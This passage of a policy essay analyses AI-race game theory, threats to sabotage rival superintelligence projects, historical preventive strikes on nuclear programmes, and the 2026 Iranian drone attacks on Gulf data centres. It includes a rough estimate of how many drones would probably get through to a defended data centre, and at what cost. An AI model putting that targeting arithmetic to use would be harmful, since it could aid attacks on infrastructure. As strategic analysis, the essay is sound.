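In the race that Tan models, each side can have a strong reason to go ahead even though both expect to be worse off. The first state to deploy its AI is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the AI turns out to be safe, D the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect:

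Leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: −(1 − π) × D

If V is 60, π is 0.5, D is 100 and I is 5, the leader expects a payoff of −25 and the follower expects −50. A state that thinks its rival is about to deploy would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects −475 and the follower −500, but the difference is still 25 because the shared loss cancels out.

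When D is 100, going first is better than following if V is above 10, but better than never deploying only if V is above 110. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". When D is 1,000, the region runs from 10 to 1,010, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

Tan contrasts this with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A state considering a surprise attack then could expect −25 if it attacked and 0, the value of peace, if it waited. It would wait, and the more destructive nuclear war became, the more it would prefer waiting. Each side could rely on this because both had weapons that would survive a first strike. In Tan's AI race, the leader faces no second strike. If its AI works, the follower can no longer threaten it, and if its AI escapes control, both states are ruined anyway.

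A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own AI a 0.5 chance of being safe and the rival's only 0.3. Following then has an expected payoff of −70, which is 45 worse than going first. If D is 1,000, the difference is 225. A Chinese warning about loss of control could therefore make an American government hurry if it trusted its own engineers more than China's.

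The model depends on some strong assumptions. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would survive, the follower would keep its independence and perhaps much else. Under Tan's formula, if the follower kept 45% of the prize, going first would make sense only if V were above 100, so the two states in the example would prefer to follow.

The model also assumes that somebody will deploy. If each state in the example could be sure that the other would wait, both would wait, since 0 is better than −25. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with two states that can each race or pause. It calculates how severe the dangers must be before pausing is in a state's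 interest, and finds that a leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a state that is behind may be tempted to cut corners. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment to his models and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

These models differ mainly on whether the race has already become unstoppable. Tan's states assume that their rival is accelerating, while states in the more hopeful models can still choose whether to race. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the more hopeful models fit it better in 2026, but they may not for long.

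Reliable sabotage could help even in Tan's race, by making it safer to wait. In the first example, the follower expects to lose 50 because it can do nothing about the leader. If it could stop the leader's project for good more than half the time, it would expect to lose less than 25, and waiting would be better than going first. Each government could then hold back because it could stop the other's project, without having to scare the other. But the sabotage would have to stop a project permanently, and the evidence so far suggests that most sabotage would only cause delay.

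### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, and his 60% chance that it would then cause a delay of at least six months, are the first two steps of a longer estimate. The third is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Together:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The other 75% covers several different outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
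|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and America carries on | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and America backs down | 25% |

In the third row, China's threat is sincere and its attack does real damage, but America doesn't give in. This is probably the most dangerous outcome, because China then has to choose between accepting defeat and using more violent attacks.

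The objections to MAIM lower different parts of the estimate. People who expect nuclear weapons to keep protecting China would lower the 70%, as would people who doubt that Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence. AI Frontiers emphasised that a rival's progress is hard to observe. This lowers both the 70% and the chance of an attack, because China might notice the danger too late. Fear of American retaliation and the lack of a clear red line also make an attack less likely. So does the possibility that China could copy American AI quickly enough to avoid falling far behind.

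If sabotage is easy to repair, China is less likely to cause even a six-month delay, and America has less reason to back down afterwards. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would lower the estimate in the same two ways. The rival's equal stakes and Tan's model bear mainly on the chance that America backs down. If that chance were 30% instead of 60%, the total would fall to about 13%.

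The 25% estimate may also be too low. Delaney treats the three judgements as largely independent, but he points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to escalate. Perhaps China would attack 80% of the time if America was going to back down and 30% if it wasn't. The average chance of an attack would still be 60%, but the overall estimate would rise from 25% to about 34%, because China would attack mostly when attacking would work.

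The estimate may also miss the cases in which deterrence works best. Delaney notes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down afterwards, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not visibly. China would then never need to attack, so a calculation that starts with a damaging attack would leave out this success.

These figures are one analyst's judgement, and no government has tested them. They are most useful for seeing what would have to be true for a threat to work. Delaney expects America to back down because its voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could attribute the slowdown to America's own safety concerns. He also thinks hawks might see any concession as weakness. A Chinese offer to stop its own most advanced research would help the president more than the hawks. If the offer raised the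 chance of America backing down from 60% to 80%, the total would rise to about 34%, and the chance that America would carry on after a damaging attack would fall from 17% to about 8%.

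## When states have attacked programmes they called a threat to survival

No government has yet attacked an AI project to stop superintelligence, so nobody can check estimates like Delaney's against experience. The nearest test is the history of nuclear weapons programmes. A country usually needs years to build its first bomb, and its rivals often see it coming and may expect to be much less safe once it succeeds. Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's programme before it produced a bomb.

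| Case | What leaders said was at stake | What they did | Could the target reply with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 1963–64 | Kennedy feared that a Chinese test would be the worst event of the 1960s | Studied air strikes, sabotage and joint action with Moscow, but did not attack | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A disputed border with a hostile neighbour | Considered a strike, but did not attack | Yes, on a small scale |
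| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Begin spoke of another Holocaust | Bombed the Osiraq reactor | No |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Perry thought the programme dangerous enough to risk a war | Considered strikes, then made a deal | Probably not |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Israelis saw a Syrian bomb as a threat to their existence | Bombed the al Kibar reactor | No |
| Israel, the US and Iran, June 2025 | Netanyahu spoke of Israel's survival | Bombed Iran's nuclear sites | No |
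| Israel, the US and Iran, from February 2026 | Netanyahu again called Iran a threat to Israel's existence | Began a much wider war | No |

None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, which suggests that attackers choose weak targets. But Israel took part in every attack, and its leaders said each time that Israel's survival was at stake. The table alone can't show whether fear or the target's weakness mattered more.

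### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Mao Zedong approved a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during the first crisis over Quemoy. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that the 1958 crisis and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan reinforced his decision. The nuclear threats of the 1950s therefore probably encouraged the programme that President Kennedy later wanted to stop.

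Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one of his advisers recalled. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered him thinking aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. Officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey by the political scientist Fuhrmann, reports that the options also included tactical nuclear weapons. The documents that Burr and Richelson obtained show that there was serious planning and that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, led much of it, although Bundy later dismissed it as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

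China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the United States still didn't attack. Kennedy had hoped to act with Moscow, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. By the late summer of 1964, when American intelligence expected a test soon, President Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

Washington had also become less frightened. In late 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. He expected the same border probes and small wars that America already faced. His study, the first thorough analysis of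 the question, came after the administration had begun exploring the use of force.

Robert Johnson's analysis reduced the loss that the United States feared, which weakened the case for a strike. Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence could have the same effect on a Chinese leader worried about American superintelligence. But the United States had several years to correct its first impression, while a government facing fully automated AI research might have only a few months.

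American intelligence also misunderstood the programme. Analysts assumed China would make its first bomb from plutonium, and the test on 16 October 1964 surprised them because the bomb used enriched uranium. An attack planned around plutonium might have missed the plants that produced the bomb's uranium. A government that watched a rival's data centres but missed a better algorithm could make a similar mistake.

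### Two crises that ended in talks

In 1969 China had only a few nuclear weapons and little ability to protect them. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities after fighting broke out on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China agreed to border talks that autumn and kept its weapons.

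The Soviet hints may have pushed Beijing into negotiating, but China could talk about the border without making itself defenceless. The case is therefore much weaker evidence that a threat of attack can make a nuclear-armed state give up a programme it thinks it needs.

The American threat to North Korea in 1994 did affect a nuclear programme. International inspectors had found irregularities at North Korean plants, and the government had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". Fuhrmann thinks they held back partly because they expected the consequences of a strike to be too severe. North Korea already had a powerful deterrent without nuclear weapons, because it had enough artillery near the border to do terrible damage to Seoul.

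The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its main nuclear facilities in exchange for energy aid and help with new reactors. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Perry's willingness to fight may have helped bring about the freeze, but North Korea also received benefits in return, and a builder of superintelligence would probably want something in return for stopping too.

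### The strikes on Iraq and Syria

Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor by saying that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that Israel "would have been lost". Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and it was under international safeguards, but neither fact reassured Begin. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

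Israel claimed that its raid on an Iraqi reactor had set Iraq's nuclear ambitions back by at least a decade, according to iranians.global. Fuhrmann is more cautious, writing that the raid destroyed the reactor but that experts still dispute its wider effects. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. Yet when the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear facilities because it didn't know they existed or where they were. Destroying a visible project may encourage states to hide the next one, which would be a serious problem for a strategy that depends on watching data centres.

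In 2007 the United States and Israel made different decisions about the same Syrian reactor, al Kibar. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, and Bush refused. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could destroy the reactor, "no sweat", but he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel bombed it in September.

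Syria was just as weak whichever country attacked it, so its weakness can't explain why Israel bombed the reactor and America did not. Israel thought its existence was at stake, while Bush didn't think America's was. This is good evidence that survival stakes can make a government more willing to strike, and it fits de Gaulle's expectation that a protector will take fewer risks for an ally than for itself. But Bush may have had other reasons not to strike. He may have guessed that Israel would act without him, and he was still fighting a war in Iraq that he had justified with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist.

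Israel never bombed Algeria's reactors, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and the two countries had poor relations. Fuhrmann argues that this was partly because they had not fought a major war, which made an Algerian bomb seem less threatening.

### The strikes on Iran

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had called an Iranian bomb a threat of "annihilation" long before he attacked Iran. In January 2012 two specialists, Fuhrmann and Kreps, thought an attack less likely than the news coverage implied. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they pointed out that Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, and that the last two heads of Israel's intelligence service had suggested a nuclear Iran would not threaten Israel's existence. Iran had also spread its programme over many sites, some perhaps secret, and had enough experts to rebuild quickly.

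Israel attacked in June 2025, more than thirteen years later. By then the two countries had a history of direct conflict, having fired missiles at each other in 2024. But Iran had also become easier to attack, because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had supported partly as a deterrent. Israel's fear and Iran's weakness increased together, so the timing of the attack doesn't show which was decisive.

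The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran after nine days and bombed three nuclear sites. President Trump described Iran's programme as a danger, but nobody seriously thought America's survival was at stake. Bush had refused to bomb a defenceless reactor for Israel in 2007, but Trump agreed to bomb a better-protected programme in 2025 after Israel had done much of the dangerous work. A protector may therefore become more willing to attack on an ally's behalf when the risk falls, even if its own stake stays small.

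On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. The war went far beyond nuclear sites, so it is hard to treat as a test of whether states will strike a single programme. It does show that an attacker may strike again within months of a raid that looked successful. The attacks on Iran support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that governments will strike unfinished projects. But a rival that had to bomb American or Chinese data centres again after eight months would risk nuclear war twice.

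### What predicted an attack

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during ongoing wars. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, for example, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They evidently did not treat the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as peacetime attacks.

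Fuhrmann's survey also lists seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's programme but didn't. India came especially close when Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about international condemnation, and Fuhrmann thinks war with Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely.

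Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for statistical patterns in attacks made and seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. Three things made a state more likely to be a target:

- It had already fought the potential attacker.
- It had a highly autocratic government.
- Its foreign policy interests differed sharply from the attacker's.

The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and worries about international condemnation did not seem to matter either. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept "substantial costs" if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

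Taken at face value, the finding about retaliation strongly supports the view that threats against AI projects are credible, but Fuhrmann's historical account is partly evidence against it. He says that the likely military consequences helped to keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea. The study groups attacks with serious consideration of them, and a government risks very little by considering a raid. Fear of retaliation might therefore do a good deal to stop a president ordering an attack, even if it does little to stop officials planning one.

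The study's more important limitation is that it covers only targets without nuclear weapons. It can show that Israel was willing to face Iraqi bombers, but not whether China would be willing to face American missiles.

The three predictors also fit American fear of China better than Chinese fear of America. The two countries fought in Korea and disagree about a great deal, but only China is an autocracy. All the attacks Fuhrmann lists on states without nuclear weapons were against undemocratic states, and he suggests that attackers expect autocrats to be less restrained. The Communist Party is unlikely to share that confidence in democratic restraint when judging America, so autocracy may be a poor predictor of what China would do.

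### Fear or weakness

In all four cases in the table where leaders said survival was at stake and the target had no nuclear weapons, they attacked. When leaders described lower stakes and the target had no nuclear weapons, as in 1963–64 and 1994, they held back. The Soviet Union also held back in 1969, when its survival was not at stake and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Claims that a programme threatens a state's survival therefore fit the record of attacks slightly better than the target's weakness does. China in 1963 and North Korea in 1994 had no usable bomb, and America attacked neither. However, one country with an unusual history carried out all four attacks, two of them against the same enemy, so it would be rash to treat them as four independent confirmations.

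Leaders also have reasons to describe the stakes in ways that justify their decisions. Begin spoke of another Holocaust shortly after the raid, when he had to defend it. Bundy played down the Chinese case after America had decided not to attack. Begin was very likely sincere. But if leaders who strike exaggerate the danger and leaders who hold back minimise it, the link between fear and attack will look stronger than it was.

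The table contains no case in which a government feared for its survival and the target had nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese decision to bomb the other's superintelligence project would be such a case. The closest precedent is probably the American response to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear arsenal in the 1950s. That arsenal would eventually be able to destroy the United States, and some prominent Americans called for a preventive attack while their country was still far ahead. Eisenhower refused, and in August 1954, seven months after Dulles announced massive retaliation, he told reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

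Eisenhower's refusal counts against the survival argument, because he faced an existential danger, had a large temporary advantage and did not use it. People who find threats against AI projects credible can reply that he could expect American bombers to keep deterring the Soviets, whereas a superintelligence might leave rival states with no deterrent. Whether this difference is real depends on how well nuclear forces could survive, which Fearon and Pimpale disagree about.

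Fuhrmann's survey includes only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear plant, but they landed nowhere near it. The United States and its allies were already bombing Iraq heavily, so Iraq had less to lose than a country at peace.

### Threats that leave no strike to count

A history of strikes tends to miss the threats that worked. Suppose ten governments would like a nuclear weapon and a rival credibly threatens to bomb any programme it finds. Six believe the threat and never start. Four go ahead, and the rival bombs one of their programmes. The threat has stopped six of the ten governments, but a historian who counted only programmes would find that the rival carried it out in one case out of four, and might conclude that the rival was usually bluffing.

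The missing cases can't be assumed to show that deterrence worked, though. A government may give up a nuclear programme because it costs too much, because an ally offers protection, or because its leaders never much wanted it. Without access to the government's records, outsiders couldn't distinguish these reasons from a successful threat. The dispute over whether China meant to invade Taiwan in 1958 has the same problem.

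The countries that do appear in the record are also unusual. They went ahead despite the risk, so they probably doubted that an attack would come, thought they could hide from it, or wanted the bomb badly enough to accept the danger. A threat that failed against Saddam Hussein might have worked on a more cautious ruler.

Selection can also hide cases where fear of retaliation prevented an attack. A government that would never dare to attack a nuclear-armed rival may not draw up plans, so historians would find no record of one. This would make states look more willing to risk retaliation than they are. Fuhrmann gives a similar example about military weakness. Zambia may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but its leaders were unlikely to consider attacking the programme because they had so little chance of destroying it.

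### Whether leaders remember bluffs

In *Calculating Credibility*, the political scientist Daryl Press concludes that leaders in a serious crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past. He studied the European crises before the Second World War, the confrontations over Berlin in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Cuban missile crisis. Governments usually worry that if they back down once, nobody will believe them the next time, but Press thinks they are mistaken.

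The 1930s are a hard test for the usual view because Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany. Press finds that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by the Allies' record of keeping or breaking commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them after it had shifted towards Germany.

Press's conclusion supports Kaufmann's point that the stakes were too low to make massive retaliation credible, but it suggests that American restraint in Korea damaged the threat's credibility less than Kaufmann thought.

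This implies that a state might let many AI improvements pass and still be able to make a credible threat later. China's long record of "final warnings" would also matter less. If Washington saw that China had the means to destroy an American project and a vital interest in doing so, it should take the threat seriously whatever Beijing had done before.

That interest is hard to observe. German leaders could count aircraft and divisions and reasonably guess what Czechoslovakia was worth to France. An American president can count Chinese missiles but can't see how much Chinese leaders fear superintelligence. Without better evidence, the president may judge that fear by what China has done so far, which is nothing. Press also studied crises that had already begun, so a reputation for bluffing could still matter earlier, by making a rival more willing to start one.

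### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Until 2026, a government that threatened to bomb data centres was threatening something hardly anyone had done. Before sunrise on 1 March, in the first days of the Iran war, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the attack on the Bahrain site was also deliberate. Banking, payments and delivery apps stopped working across the region.

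On 3 April an Iranian general threatened to attack Stargate, a $30 billion data centre campus that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) explains that the attack was conditional on Trump carrying out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. This was deterrence by punishment, and it resembled Dulles's policy in one respect, since Iran would answer an attack on its power plants by hitting an expensive target in another country. A ceasefire began five days later, but Trump might have held back anyway, so nobody can say whether the threat had any effect.

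The ceasefire didn't end the attacks. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (Al Bawaba, *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain*, 2026). They said they had destroyed the site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images showed extensive damage. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's campaign, and by August the two countries had hit at least five data centres between them (Goldman, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026).

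*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September, about six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The strikes did lasting harm to particular buildings, but much of the computing could continue elsewhere. A builder of superintelligence with spare data centres might recover in the same way.

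### How hard a data centre is to defend

Iran did a great deal of damage with cheap drones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues worried about hypersonic missiles. Sam Winter-Levy told the *Financial Times* that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its chillers, without hitting the computers. An energy executive quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

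Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, is more optimistic. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, calculates that about 95% of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched by 6 May caused no impact, and concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible". That is less comforting for any single building than it sounds. If each drone has a 4.9% chance of getting through, and Iran sends 60 at the same site, the chance that at least one hits is:

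1 − (1 − 0.049)^60 ≈ 0.95

At $5,000 each, 60 drones would cost $300,000. Even at ten times that price, they would cost $3 million, a tiny fraction of $20 billion. This calculation is only a rough guide, because one hit might not disable the whole site and a defender could concentrate its weapons around an important site.

Building underground would help, but it is slow and expensive. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes a bunker developer's estimate of more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the price of building from scratch above ground. The developer expects an underground data centre to take more than three years, against one and a half to three for an ordinary one. These figures come from someone who sells bunkers, but they fit Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that protecting its data centres would slow a country down.

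The attacks also made some investors hesitate. By mid-September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Goldman reports that insurance for data centres had become much more expensive and was sometimes unavailable.

The Gulf governments were harder to discourage. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar. Soliman explains that these governments see AI as the basis of their economies after oil and can wait decades for a return, while American technology companies answer to shareholders. A state that believed its survival depended on superintelligence would presumably be at least as hard to discourage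 as one trying to diversify its economy.

### Why Iran's attacks are weak evidence about prevention

The 2026 attacks showed that a government can put large data centres out of action for months, and that at least two governments are willing to attack them during a war. The attacks are much weaker evidence of whether a state at peace would bomb a data centre to prevent superintelligence.

The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran when it launched a drone at Amazon, so adding data centres to its targets created little extra risk (q), and even a modest military or political gain could make the attacks worthwhile. China and the United States are at peace, so either would have to accept the whole risk of starting a war by attacking the other's data centres.

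Iran was not trying to stop a dangerous AI either. The sites it struck hosted ordinary cloud services for banks and shops. RUSI's researchers suggest it wanted to impose costs on Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war. Iran said it struck Bahrain again in July because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly blames Washington for putting the region's data centres to military use.

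RUSI's researchers think Iran probably didn't know whether the buildings it hit were used for any military work. It hardly needed to know that to frighten investors. But an attacker trying to prevent superintelligence would need to know which buildings were being used for the dangerous project, and cloud companies can move work between sites without telling anyone.

The American response was fairly restrained, since the United States hit an Iranian data centre but did not use nuclear weapons. This is slight evidence that a war can include such attacks without becoming nuclear. But the damaged buildings were in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. An American president would probably react very differently if Chinese missiles landed in Virginia.
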